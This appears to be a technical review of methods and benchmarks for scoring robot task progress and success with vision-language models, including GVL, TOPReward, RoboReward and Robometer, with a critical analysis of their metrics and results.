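Ma and colleagues interpret the averages as a measure of data quality. Human operators recorded RT-1 and Bridge with fairly fixed cameras. In QT-Opt and RoboNet, robots collected the data themselves with scripted or random movements, so many trajectories do not progress steadily towards a goal. The researchers also examined some low-scoring trajectories from DROID, a large set of household recordings, and found that the camera often missed the robot's movement or had its view of the arm or object blocked.

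This interpretation is plausible for DROID but not for RoboNet's VOC of −0.85. If a model can't tell which frame comes first, its VOC should be around 0. For *n* frames in random order, the standard deviation of VOC is 1/√(*n* − 1), or 0.19 for 30 frames. An average of −0.85 would mean that Gemini put the frames of most videos in almost perfect reverse order.

More likely, the model often gave no usable answer. Ma and colleagues mention that refusals and wrongly formatted answers are scored as a VOC of −1 in their results. If 17 of the 20 RoboNet trajectories ended that way and the other three averaged 0, the result would be exactly −0.85. Both models' score of −1.00 on the DLR dataset also supports this explanation. If so, the large gaps between the two models on RoboNet and D3Field partly reflect how often each model gave a usable answer.

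The second, harder test used 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, with two demonstrations of each. The median VOC was 0.12, and just over 60 per cent of the VOCs were positive. With one example of the same task in the prompt, the median rose to 0.37 and 90 per cent were positive. On 13 of the tasks, the average VOC kept rising as the researchers added more examples, up to five.

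The examples clearly help, and not only by teaching the model about the task. An example from a different task also raised VOC, though by less. Ma and colleagues note that it still shows the answer format and gives a general idea of progress. Videos of people doing the same tasks also helped. Even with an example, the model did not reliably put the shuffled frames in order. About 95 per cent of random orderings of 30 frames have a VOC between −0.36 and 0.36, so roughly half of the individual results were no better than a random ordering could achieve by chance.

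### Detecting success from the order

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect whether an attempt had succeeded. They reasoned that a failed attempt often contains repeated or irregular movements, which make its frames hard to put in order. Their detector classifies an attempt as a success if its VOC with shuffled frames is at least 0.5, regardless of the final percentage.

They tested the detector on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 1,000 attempts at each by a policy that succeeded about half the time. The detector was right in 71 per cent of cases, or 75 per cent with one example. When the same model was given the whole video and asked whether the task had succeeded, it was right in 62 per cent of cases, or 63 per cent if it first wrote out its reasoning.

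Without an example, the detector's precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful attempts that it accepted) were both 0.71. With equal numbers of successes and failures, this means that it also accepted about 29 per cent of failed attempts, which accuracy alone does not show.

The published precision with one example is 0.85 and the recall is 0.70, but the two columns appear to be swapped. The same table gives the direct question a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73. That is impossible if half the attempts succeed, because a detector with that recall would have a precision of 0.42 even if it accepted every failure. With the columns exchanged, all the rows roughly match the reported accuracies. They also fit the researchers' remark that the model was biased towards answering "failure" when asked directly. On this reading, the example helped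 the detector find 85 per cent of the successes, but it still accepted about 35 per cent of the failures.

The distribution of VOC values helps explain these errors. Successful attempts mostly had high values, while the values for failed attempts were spread roughly evenly from −1 to 1. Ma and colleagues take the even spread as a sign that the model could not recover the order of the frames. But random orderings would produce values clustered around 0, with well under 1 per cent above 0.5, whereas an even spread puts a quarter of them above 0.5.

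The model must therefore have found a strong order in many of the failed attempts. One would expect this if, for example, a robot completes most of the steps and then misses the last one, since the frames of such an attempt are easy to sort. If the robot instead drops the object and ends up near its starting position, the late frames look like early ones and VOC can be negative.

Without the shuffle, the percentages rose from frame to frame in both successes and failures. VOC was therefore high for both, and the two distributions were almost the same, so no threshold could separate them. The detector works only because shuffling makes some failed attempts hard to put in order.

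### What else lowers or raises VOC

A low VOC does not always mean the robot failed. Ma and colleagues also used these values to train policies on real two-armed robots, using only successful demonstrations. The average VOC was 0.73 for handing over a banana but only 0.09 for opening a drawer and 0.19 for removing gears. In the last two tasks, the camera above the table did not show enough detail to distinguish the stages. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would reject many of these successful demonstrations.

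Repetitive tasks cause a different problem. Ma and colleagues state that VOC is best suited to tasks in which the frames of an expert trajectory have only one possible order, and they name wiping and stirring as difficult cases. A spoon in a bowl can look the same after ten turns as after twenty, and then even a model that recognises every object and movement can't put the two frames in order.

Instructions can also be too vague. Budzianowski and colleagues used the method to look for problems in robot datasets shared online. In one, the instruction was for a toy excavator to dig up grass and dump it in a truck. The estimated progress often fell during the recordings, which the researchers attributed to the lack of a set amount of grass in the instruction. In another dataset, the robot had to move a vial to "another pocket", but the instruction didn't specify which one. In a set of chess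 moves, the model could not interpret the instruction well, and the lighting often blinded the camera.

In these cases a low VOC is a good reason to look at the recordings, but it doesn't identify the cause. The shape of a single curve can be more informative. In one dataset with a high average VOC, Budzianowski and colleagues noticed that the curve for episode 93 differed clearly from the other 149, and found that the episode showed a faulty attempt.

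VOC can also be low because the score correctly falls after a mistake. For this reason, *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) also calculates the rank correlation between the predictions and progress labels that fall when the robot makes an error. *ProcVLM* (2026) instead computes VOC only on successful trajectories. For failed ones, it compares the first frame where predicted progress reaches its maximum with the point where a human annotator judged that the attempt went wrong.

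Even when the frames are shuffled, a high VOC can't show whether the model recognised that the task was finished, because VOC depends only on ranks. Budzianowski and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for good data.

### OpenGVL

Budzianowski and colleagues repeated the shuffled-frame test with 13 models, ten of them openly available. They took 50 episodes from each of four datasets and sampled 15 frames per episode, so that models with shorter input limits could be included. The table shows the average VOC for six of the models. The first number in each cell is the score without examples, and the second is the score with two examples.

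| Model | Door opening | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B (open) | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.18 | −0.05 / 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-27B (open) | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.14 |
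| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (open) | 0.00 / 0.01 | −0.01 / −0.02 | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.02 / −0.01 |

Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger models generally did better. The researchers estimate that the open models reached about 60 to 70 per cent of the best commercial scores. Most models did best on door tasks, perhaps because the door's angle directly shows how far the task has progressed. Giving the models examples did not always help. With two examples, GPT-4o's VOC on the Franka recordings fell from 0.53 to 0.29.

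The Franka results also show how much VOC depends on the model. In the original GVL study, Gemini-1.5-Pro's average VOC on this dataset was −0.46, which would suggest very poor data, but Gemini-2.5-Pro later reached 0.41. The newer test used fewer frames and a different sample of episodes, but the quality of the dataset had not changed.

To make sure that models hadn't seen the recordings in training, Budzianowski and colleagues added two unpublished sets of videos. Both show the assembly of an electronic device with sub-millimetre precision, one by a person and one by two robot arms. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average VOC on the two sets was 0.05 and 0.18 without examples, and 0.66 and 0.74 with two examples. The model could learn the order of the steps from the examples, but it apparently couldn't work it out from the instruction.

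For the smallest models, VOC partly measured whether they could answer in the right form. The detailed results mark 38 of the smallest Qwen model's 50 answers on the door videos as mismatched, presumably because the percentages did not correspond to the frames. The standard deviation of its VOC values was 0.11, while random orderings of 15 frames would give 0.27, which suggests that unusable answers counted as 0. The original study counted them as −1, so the two studies' averages aren't directly comparable for models that often give unusable answers.

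Comparisons between shuffled and ordered methods are even more misleading. *VITA* (2025) compares GVL with two models that process the frames in chronological order, one of them a version of CLIP with a recurrent network, which has memory. Both had consistently higher VOC than GVL, and *VITA* concludes that preserving the order is important for estimating progress. But a network with memory can count frames, as de Boer and colleagues found with their progress predictors, and counting is enough for a high VOC on an expert trajectory. GVL can't use this shortcut because it sees the frames shuffled, so the comparison can't show which model better recognises how far the task has come.

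### TOPReward

Chen and colleagues thought open models did poorly with GVL because it required them to track many shuffled frames, follow a format and write sensible numbers, and they could fail at any of these even if they understood the video. TOPReward, published in February 2026, avoids all three requirements by using the probability the model assigns to "True" over longer and longer stretches of the video.

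At each of several evenly spaced points *t* in the video, the raw score is

$$r_t=\log P(\text{“True”}\mid \text{frames }1\text{ to }t,\ \text{statement})$$

The logarithm is always 0 or less. To get a progress curve from 0 to 1, the method rescales the scores within each video:

$$s_t=\frac{r_t-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Raw scores of −6, −4, −3 and −1 are rescaled to 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A failed attempt with raw scores of −6, −5.2, −4.8 and −4 gives exactly the same curve, although the probability of "True" at the end is only 2 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in the first example. The rescaled curve always reaches 1 somewhere unless the raw score never changes, in which case a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The curve can therefore show only when a video scored highest, and comparisons between videos have to use the raw scores.

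The researchers chose "True" because its probability at the end of a video differed most between successful and failed attempts. They also tried the probability of the whole instruction given the video, but this worked less well. They think this is because the model assigns a high probability to the name of any object in the picture, even if the robot does nothing with it.

With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward had a mean VOC of 0.947 on 497 successful episodes of 113 real-robot tasks. GVL with the same model averaged between 0.16 and 0.54 on each of the collection's four datasets. On 39 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the original version of the study reports 0.857 for TOPReward and 0.194 for GVL. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, GVL scored higher, at 0.541 compared with 0.433 for TOPReward.

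Chen and colleagues attribute the Gemini result to the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, which Google's interface adds automatically. When they added such markers to the prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, its mean VOC on three of the datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500. The videos and the model were the same, so the 0.947 depends heavily on the exact form of the prompt.

TOPReward's figures come from frames shown in order, not shuffled, and each later score comes from a longer video. A model that became more likely to answer "True" simply because a video was longer would get a VOC of 1. TOPReward differs from GVL both in how the model expresses its answer and in whether it can use elapsed time, and either difference could explain the higher VOC. A useful control would be to give TOPReward longer and longer videos of a robot standing still. Liu and colleagues later ran a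 related check by playing videos backwards.

The study's own failed attempts provide some evidence. On a separate set of 156 episodes that included both successes and failures, TOPReward's mean VOC was 0.943 for the successes and 0.946 for the failures. Chen and colleagues describe this as a weakness of VOC. They observed that the robots in the failed attempts often made progress early on and then moved about at random, so that true progress rose and then levelled off. VOC hardly penalises this. If the scores rise at first and the last *k* of *n* are all equal, then

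$$\mathrm{VOC}=\sqrt{1-\frac{k^3-k}{n^3-n}}$$

With 30 frames, an attempt that stalls halfway has a value-order correlation (VOC) of 0.94. In the researchers' illustration, invented curves that level off at 80, 50 and 30 per cent completion all have a VOC of at least 0.85.

This explains why VOC is a poor way to detect failure with TOPReward, but it may not fully explain the equal averages. Real scores fluctuate a little, and random fluctuations after a halfway stall would reduce the expected VOC to about 0.88. The study doesn't report when the failed robots stalled. If most stalled early, TOPReward's scores must have kept rising while the robots moved about aimlessly, but if they stalled near the end, the scores could have tracked progress correctly.

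On the same set of attempts, VOC did separate successes from failures when it came from shuffled frames and a strong model. The measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, GVL's VOC reached 0.823. TOPReward reached 0.826 using the average raw score over the last three points. With Qwen3-VL-8B, GVL was close to chance at 0.519. TOPReward reached 0.654, so it still scored the failed attempt higher in about a third of the pairs. Shuffling thus matters here, as in the original GVL study, because it makes aimless movement hard to put in order.

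A later test shows that TOPReward can rise when the robot makes no progress on the task. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot picking up and placing one of two objects on a table. They scored each of 500 videos twice, once with the correct instruction and once with one that named the other object. The robot never approached the other object, so true progress on the second instruction stayed at 0.

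With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward had a VOC of 0.930 on the correct instructions. On the wrong ones, its score still rose during about 63 per cent of the video, but the highest score was on average 0.685 below the final score for the correct ones. The instruction therefore affected how high the score went, but part of the upward trend occurred regardless of the instruction. A larger version of Qwen gave nearly the same result.

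Hu and colleagues propose a method in which one instance of a model lists the events in a video and another checks them against selected frames before it assigns any progress. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached a VOC of 0.995, and its score rose only about 8 per cent of the time when it was given the wrong instructions. On VOC alone, the two methods differ by less than 0.07.

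## RoboReward and the grading of near-misses and partial completion

RoboReward, published in January 2026, tests whether a model can tell a finished task from an almost finished one, which VOC does not measure. Lee and colleagues built a collection of graded robot videos, a benchmark called RoboRewardBench, and two reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each grade, from 1 to 5, reflects only how the attempt ends. The researchers chose these five grades over a continuous scale because people can assign them more consistently.

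### Turning successes into failures

Open X-Embodiment consists of demonstrations, so on a five-grade scale all of its videos get a 5. A scorer that always answered 5 would make no errors on them, so training only on these videos would not teach a model to give lower grades. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) explain in *Position* that failures are scarce because every robot attempt takes time and can damage hardware, and because researchers who train robots by imitation usually filter out failed attempts.

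Lee and colleagues did have one large source of natural failures: RoboArena, a project that compares robot policies on real hardware. Human evaluators in RoboArena score each attempt from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted these scores into the five grades. But RoboArena uses only one robot set-up, so to get failures from other robots, they altered recordings of successful attempts in two ways.

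*Counterfactual relabelling* keeps the video and changes the instruction, so that a success at one task becomes a failure at another. This reverses an older technique, hindsight experience replay, which turns a failed attempt into a success by treating whatever the robot achieved as the goal. First, GPT-5 mini describes the video, sampled at one frame per second, and plans a different kind of failure for each grade from 1 to 4. A small language model, Qwen3, then writes the instructions one at a time. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks the grades and rejects inconsistent sets. Instructions may mention only visible objects and may not set a goal that was already met at the start.

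*Temporal clipping* keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. GPT-5 mini checks these grades too. The training set, which also includes the original successes and the RoboArena attempts, has 45,072 examples.

### Five grades for one video

One of the videos shows a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. The table pairs this video with one instruction for each grade. Lee and colleagues give the shelf instruction as an example of partial progress and the instruction to clean the pot as an example of no success. The instructions for grades 2 and 4 are hypothetical. Grade 2 requires that six vegetables were on the counter, and grade 4 that the pepper ends up on its side.

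| Grade | End state required by the scale | Instruction for the same video |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no success | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed | Clean the pot on the stove |
| 2, minimal progress | A small change towards the goal, but not enough | Put all six vegetables in the pot |
| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | Place the pepper on the shelf |
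| 4, near completion | The right place and intent, but one minor requirement is unmet | Place the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up |
| 5, perfect completion | Every requirement is met | Place the pepper in the pot |

An attempt scores 3 if the robot missed a major requirement and 4 if it missed only a minor one. The identity of the main object and its position relative to the target are major requirements. Minor ones include the object's exact orientation and whether a cloth is still underneath it. The attempt at the shelf instruction scores 3 because the robot moved the right object to the wrong place.

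For example, clipping could cut one video at several points while keeping the instruction "Place the pepper in the pot." A clip that ends with the gripper above the untouched pepper gets a 1 because nothing relevant has changed. One that ends just after the robot lifts the pepper gets a 2. If the clip ends with the pepper hanging over the pot, the main spatial relation is still missing, which suggests a 3. A clip that ends a moment later, with the pepper inside the pot but the gripper still closed, gets a 4 because the scale counts failure to let go as a minor omission.

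RoboReward's prompt for planning new instructions forbids phrases such as "release the gripper" for grades 2 to 4, so examples that depend on whether the robot has let go must come mainly from clips or from RoboArena. The clips are cut at fixed fractions of the video and may miss the moment of release.

The scale is also unclear about a common near-miss, the right movement with the wrong object. The checking prompt lists handling the wrong object as an example of grade 1, but elsewhere includes wrong object identity among the errors that lead to a 3. It also has GPT-5 mini reject an example if the object named in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video. That rule seems intended to catch misnamed objects, but applied strictly, it would also remove many wrong-object failures.

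### RoboRewardBench

The benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot and shares no task descriptions with the training set. A person checked every example, but did not grade the video independently. They saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's explanation of it, and rejected the example if the grade did not fit. Discarding these examples probably removed many ambiguous endings, so the benchmark may be easier than grading everything a robot does.

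Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including their own two. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade *r̂<sub>i</sub>* and the correct grade *r<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

An error of 1 means that a model is off by one grade on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Overall rank | Overall error | Error on RoboArena | Error on the other datasets |
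|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 | 0.801 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 0.902 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B with further training, so comparing those two rows shows the effect of the training. The error fell by 0.23 on the datasets with constructed failures but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. For the 4B model, the two improvements were closer, at 0.19 and 0.12.

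The overall error gives each of the 23 datasets equal weight, so RoboArena, with 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes, counts as much as a dataset with 19. If every episode counted equally, the errors for RoboReward 8B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 would be 0.70, 0.76 and 0.90. The order would stay the same, but RoboReward 8B's narrow lead over GPT-5 mini would more than double.

Performance also varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. On Austin VIOLA, which includes setting a table and making coffee, its error was 1.20, while GPT-5 mini's was 0.32.

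GPT-5 mini's second place needs some caution because it helped make and check the labels, which gave it an advantage in predicting any grade it had influenced. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people, it ranked fifth, slightly behind the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B. It still did better there than GPT-5, so its lead over the larger model can't come only from its role in the labelling.

Newer general models reach similar results without special training. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists an error of 0.66 for GPT-5.5, and 0.63 when the model reasons for longer. The paper's own prompting method also reached 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra.

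### What an average error hides

Lee and colleagues report errors by dataset, but not by grade or type of constructed failure. The average error alone can't show whether a model recognises partial completion. To see why, suppose the five grades are equally common and consider four scorers that make perfectly consistent mistakes.

| Scorer | Answers when the correct grades are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mean absolute error |
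|---|---|---|
| Always gives the middle grade | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 |
| Recognises only finished tasks | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5 | 0.8 |
| Accepts every near completion as finished | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 0.2 |
| Never gives the top grade | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.2 |

The second scorer is an end-state detector. It cannot distinguish a robot that did nothing from one that missed a single detail, yet its error of 0.8 would beat 20 of the 22 models on the benchmark. If all grades are equally common, a scorer can get below 0.8 only by distinguishing at least some of the unfinished states. RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini would fall below this threshold, although the real benchmark may have a different mix of grades.

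The third scorer would easily come first on the benchmark but would give false credit to every near-miss at grade 4. The fourth scorer's error is the same size, but it gives no false credit. A robot that stops when it gets a 5 would stop with the work unfinished under the third scorer and would never stop under the fourth.

The average error is also least informative about the size of mistakes for grades 2 to 4. A model can be wrong by four grades on a complete success or a complete failure, but by at most two on a 3. A scorer that has learned nothing and always answers 3 would have no error on partial completion and an error of at most one grade on 2s and 4s. A table of correct grades against predicted grades would reveal this. The share of 4s that a model grades as 5 would be especially useful because it measures false credit for near-misses.

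RoboArena's evaluators scored how well the robot did from 0 to 100, without counting major and minor requirements. A 4 in the training data can therefore mean either a fairly high human score or one missed detail. The human check on the benchmark reduces this inconsistency, because the checkers had to apply the five-grade scale to RoboArena videos too.

### Three misjudged attempts

Lee and colleagues also published three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data and designed partly to estimate progress. In the first, the robot was told to pull out a drawer. The gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave a 5. In the second, a robot given the same instruction opened the drawer but got a 2. In the third, the robot was told to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. The last frame showed the toy hovering above the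 towel, but the model again gave a 5.

On the five-grade scale, the closed drawer should get a 1 and the opened drawer a 5, so these two answers are off by four and three grades. The hovering toy should get a 3 or 4, so that mistake adds only one or two grades to the total error, although it is the clearest case of a near-miss accepted as a success.

The researchers asked the model to describe the videos in detail. It recognised the objects well, down to the label on a can of green beans. It then wrote that the gripper had closed around the drawer's handle and dragged the box, and that the robot had placed the monkey on the towel. Its description of the successful drawer attempt ended with the gripper apparently ready to grasp the handle. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model fills in a typical sequence of events instead of following what happens.

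This plausibly explains the two false successes but not the opened drawer, where a typical story would have ended in success. The time stamps in that description stop at three seconds, compared with seven or eight in the others, so the model may have received too few frames of the drawer moving. The descriptions also came from a separate request, so they may not reflect how the model chose its grades. Three selected examples cannot show how common such mistakes are.

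The prompting method of Memmel and colleagues is meant to prevent the model from reporting successes that didn't happen. The first request asks the model to describe the video, giving it a list of objects to mention but not the instruction. The second request asks for a grade of that description against a written account of what success would look like. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method reduced the error on RoboRewardBench from 0.92 to 0.70. Its grading prompt also spells out the difference between grades 3 and 4, which may account for part of the improvement.

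Hiding the instruction may not prevent these errors, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was asked only for a description and still described the grasp and the placement, neither of which happened. The drawer's handle and the towel beneath the toy already suggest what the robot is supposed to do.

Training on RoboReward's data doesn't remove the problem either. In one of Memmel and colleagues' tests, a robot had to press the Enter key on a keyboard. In the failed attempt, the gripper came close to the key without pressing it, and RoboReward scored this as a success. The main visible difference between success and failure was a small change on the computer screen, which had disappeared by the last frame.

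### How good are the constructed failures?

Relabelling is a good test of whether a scorer uses the instruction, because the same video appears with several grades. The length of the recording, the final position of the arm and the smoothness of the movement therefore can't determine the answer. A scorer that ignores the instruction must give the video the same grade every time, so if each video appeared once with every grade, its average error would be at least 1.2. Clipping tests whether the scorer uses the video, because the instruction stays the same and only the video can explain the difference in grade.

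Relabelling tests language at least as much as perception, however. To reject "Place the pepper on the shelf", a model must interpret the instruction and recognise that the pepper is in a pot, but it does not need to detect a loose grip or a gap of a few millimetres. In their review, Liang and colleagues contrast this with a robot actually putting an object in the wrong place, where the instruction stays the same and one spatial relation in the scene is wrong. The robot in a relabelled video has also carried out its original task competently, so nothing in its behaviour looks like a mistake.

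A scorer may also be able to guess the grade from the wording of the instruction. People wrote the original instructions and a language model only tidied them up, but the same model wrote the instructions for grades 1 to 4 itself. It had to match the original style while making the task stricter or different, so a scorer could learn that an instruction with an unusual extra condition tends to go with a 4. Testing scorers on the instructions without the videos would show how well they can predict grades from wording alone.

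Clips have a different weakness, because a clipped success shows an unfinished attempt, which often looks quite different from a failed one. Suppose the robot grips the pepper badly, drops it beside the pot, then continues to the pot, opens its empty gripper and withdraws. The video ends with the arm at rest and the pepper on the stove. A clip of a successful run contains no slip or empty gripper, and often stops mid-movement. From clips alone, a model could learn to judge whether a task is finished by whether the arm has withdrawn or is still in mid-air. Relabelled videos make this rule less useful, since the arm has usually withdrawn in those videos too, but they don't show what a slip looks like.

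Clipping also links progress to time again, because longer clips of the same successful video normally deserve higher grades. A scorer can therefore grade them well by detecting how far the usual sequence of movements has gone, without checking whether each movement had its intended effect.

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, likewise say that failure examples made from videos of successes are easy to produce but indirect. They collected more realistic failures from four sources: an operator guiding the robot arm through a mistake, attempts by a robot policy, people failing at the task by hand, and scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene. Guiding the arm is especially slow because the operator has to record the movement, put every object back and replay it for the camera. Their experiments compare these four sources with each other but not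 with relabelled or clipped videos, so they don't show how much the added realism helps.

Tian and colleagues argue that altered videos of successes cannot faithfully represent the failures of a robot that reacts to its own mistakes. Their example is ReWiND, which was trained partly on reversed videos. On RoboArena, ReWiND agreed with human comparisons much better for simple pick-and-place tasks than for tool use. But GVL, which was not trained on altered videos, showed the same decline, so the cause may be the difficulty of the tasks.

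Another of their experiments supports the argument better. They ran GVL on GPT-5 and added examples of failure to its prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped, but adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. The images evidently contain information that the descriptions leave out.

Lee and colleagues defend their method mainly for its breadth. It creates failures for many robots and scenes without new recordings or fabricated images, and relabelling forces a model to attend to the instruction. They accept that some training labels will be wrong, but expect the strict automatic check to remove many bad examples and RoboArena's human scores to keep the grades realistic. They also trained the 4B model on three data mixtures to measure what the constructed failures contribute.

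| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena and unaltered successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

The overall error fell by more than 40 per cent, while the error on RoboArena hardly changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single robot set-up are not enough for broad coverage, and that constructed failures are needed. The first row supports the point about coverage. Without constructed failures, every training video from outside RoboArena had a grade of 5, so training encouraged the model to give high grades to anything that resembled those recordings.

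The same figures also fit the less favourable explanation that the model learned to recognise constructed failures in particular. The improvement appears on datasets whose failures the researchers made by relabelling and clipping, but not on RoboArena, the only dataset with natural failures. The RoboArena result is inconclusive, because all three mixtures already included thousands of its attempts, which left less for the constructed failures to add.

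A fairer test would use natural failures from robots for which the model was trained only on constructed failures. Liang and colleagues later tested RoboReward on natural failures from five types of robot. It was good at picking out completed attempts but missed most losses of progress.

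## Robometer and FailBench on telling success from failure

RoboReward's developers made many of its failure examples by altering recordings of successes, so it remains unclear how well models judge real failures. Two studies from 2026 use real failures. In March, Liang and colleagues released Robometer, a reward model trained partly on failed attempts, and tested whether it ranks better attempts above worse ones. In September, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well thirteen other models could tell whether each of 2,197 attempts had succeeded.

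### Three measures of separation

Suppose a robot tries four times to put a cup on a shelf. The two successful attempts get final scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the two failed attempts get 0.7 and 0.2. The success scores higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so *pairwise ranking* is 0.75.

*Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub>* also works with more than two levels of quality. Suppose a successful attempt ends with a score of 0.9, a clumsy attempt that does part of the task with 0.4, and a complete failure with 0.5. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ<sub>a</sub> is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If the last two attempts tied at 0.5, their pair would count neither for nor against the scorer, and τ<sub>a</sub> would be 0.67. Without ties, τ<sub>a</sub> is twice the share of correct pairs, minus 1, so a value of 0.64 means 82 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

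*Balanced accuracy* applies to yes-or-no verdicts:

$$\mathrm{BA}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes accepted}}{\text{all successes}}+\frac{\text{failures rejected}}{\text{all failures}}\right)$$

If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, the scorer accepts both successful attempts with the cup and rejects one of the two failures, for a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Halving every score would not change the ranking, but the scorer would then reject all four attempts, and its balanced accuracy would fall to chance level, 0.5.

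Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is more common. RoboFAC-7B, a model fine-tuned to analyse robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6 per cent. The published test had 960 failures and 244 successes, so a model that always answered "failure" would have been right 79.7 per cent of the time. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B on 30 failures and 30 successes. It recognised all the failures but only two of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

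All three measures use only the final score or verdict. A scorer that produced random numbers until the last frame and then judged the outcome correctly would get full marks on all three, but it would be useless for guiding the robot during the attempt.

### How Robometer learns from failed attempts

Robometer is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL-4B with further training on more than a million recordings, mostly of robots but also of people. During training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length can't serve as a sign of quality. It has three outputs:

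- For each frame of the first video, it estimates task progress. The model spreads its probability over ten levels between 0 and 1, and the estimate is their weighted average.
- For each of the same frames, a separate success output gives the probability that the task is already finished.
- For the two videos together, a preference output gives the probability that the first one fulfils the instruction better.

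The training loss is the sum of one loss per output. The preference loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the better video. This loss is 0.31 when *p* is 0.73 and 1.31 when *p* is 0.27.

The comparisons make failed attempts usable. The usual *t*/*T* labels don't fit an attempt in which the robot drops the cup, and correcting them would require someone to judge the recording frame by frame. But ranking a successful attempt at the same task above it doesn't take that work. When the first video shows a failure without a progress score, Liang and colleagues leave out the progress loss and use the comparison.

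The failed attempt therefore provides no target for the progress output and can affect it only through the network that all three outputs share. To choose the better video, the network has to detect the dropped cup in some way, and the progress output can then use the same information. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will, so experiments are needed to show whether it does.

Two other kinds of comparison need no failed attempts. One pairs a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task, whose progress target is 0 throughout. The other pairs a stretch of an expert trajectory with a version played partly or entirely backwards. Comparisons also make it possible to use datasets in which operators stopped recording at very different times after finishing, which would make *t*/*T* labels unreliable.

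The model sees both videos at once, and it performed better on unfamiliar robots as a result. Its τ<sub>a</sub> was 0.64, compared with 0.33 for a version that scored each video separately and compared the scores only in the loss.

### Results on new recordings

For the main test, the researchers recorded robots at three universities, so that the videos could not have been in any model's training data. (The total in the study's text is 976 recordings, but its breakdown by robot adds up to 571.) They measured VOC, in the Pearson form, on successful attempts only. For τ<sub>a</sub>, they compared the final scores of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task.

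| Scorer | VOC | Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Robo-Dopamine is a fine-tuned progress model that normally also receives a goal image, but it did not get one here. TOPReward's VOC is far below the 0.947 its developers reported, but they used different recordings and the Spearman form of VOC.

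Robometer and RoboReward 4B have the same base model. With the same training data, Robometer's τ<sub>a</sub> was 0.05 higher, and the larger dataset added another 0.09. The method therefore seems to help, but more of the advantage comes from the data.

RoboReward's average VOC of 0.88 suggests that it distinguished some unfinished states from one another as well as recognising end states, perhaps because its training included clips that end early. Its developers trained it to grade whole episodes, and Liang and colleagues obtained a curve by running it separately on each frame. A score that jumps once from 0 to 1 has a Pearson correlation with time of at most about 0.87, and reaches that only if the jump comes halfway through the video.

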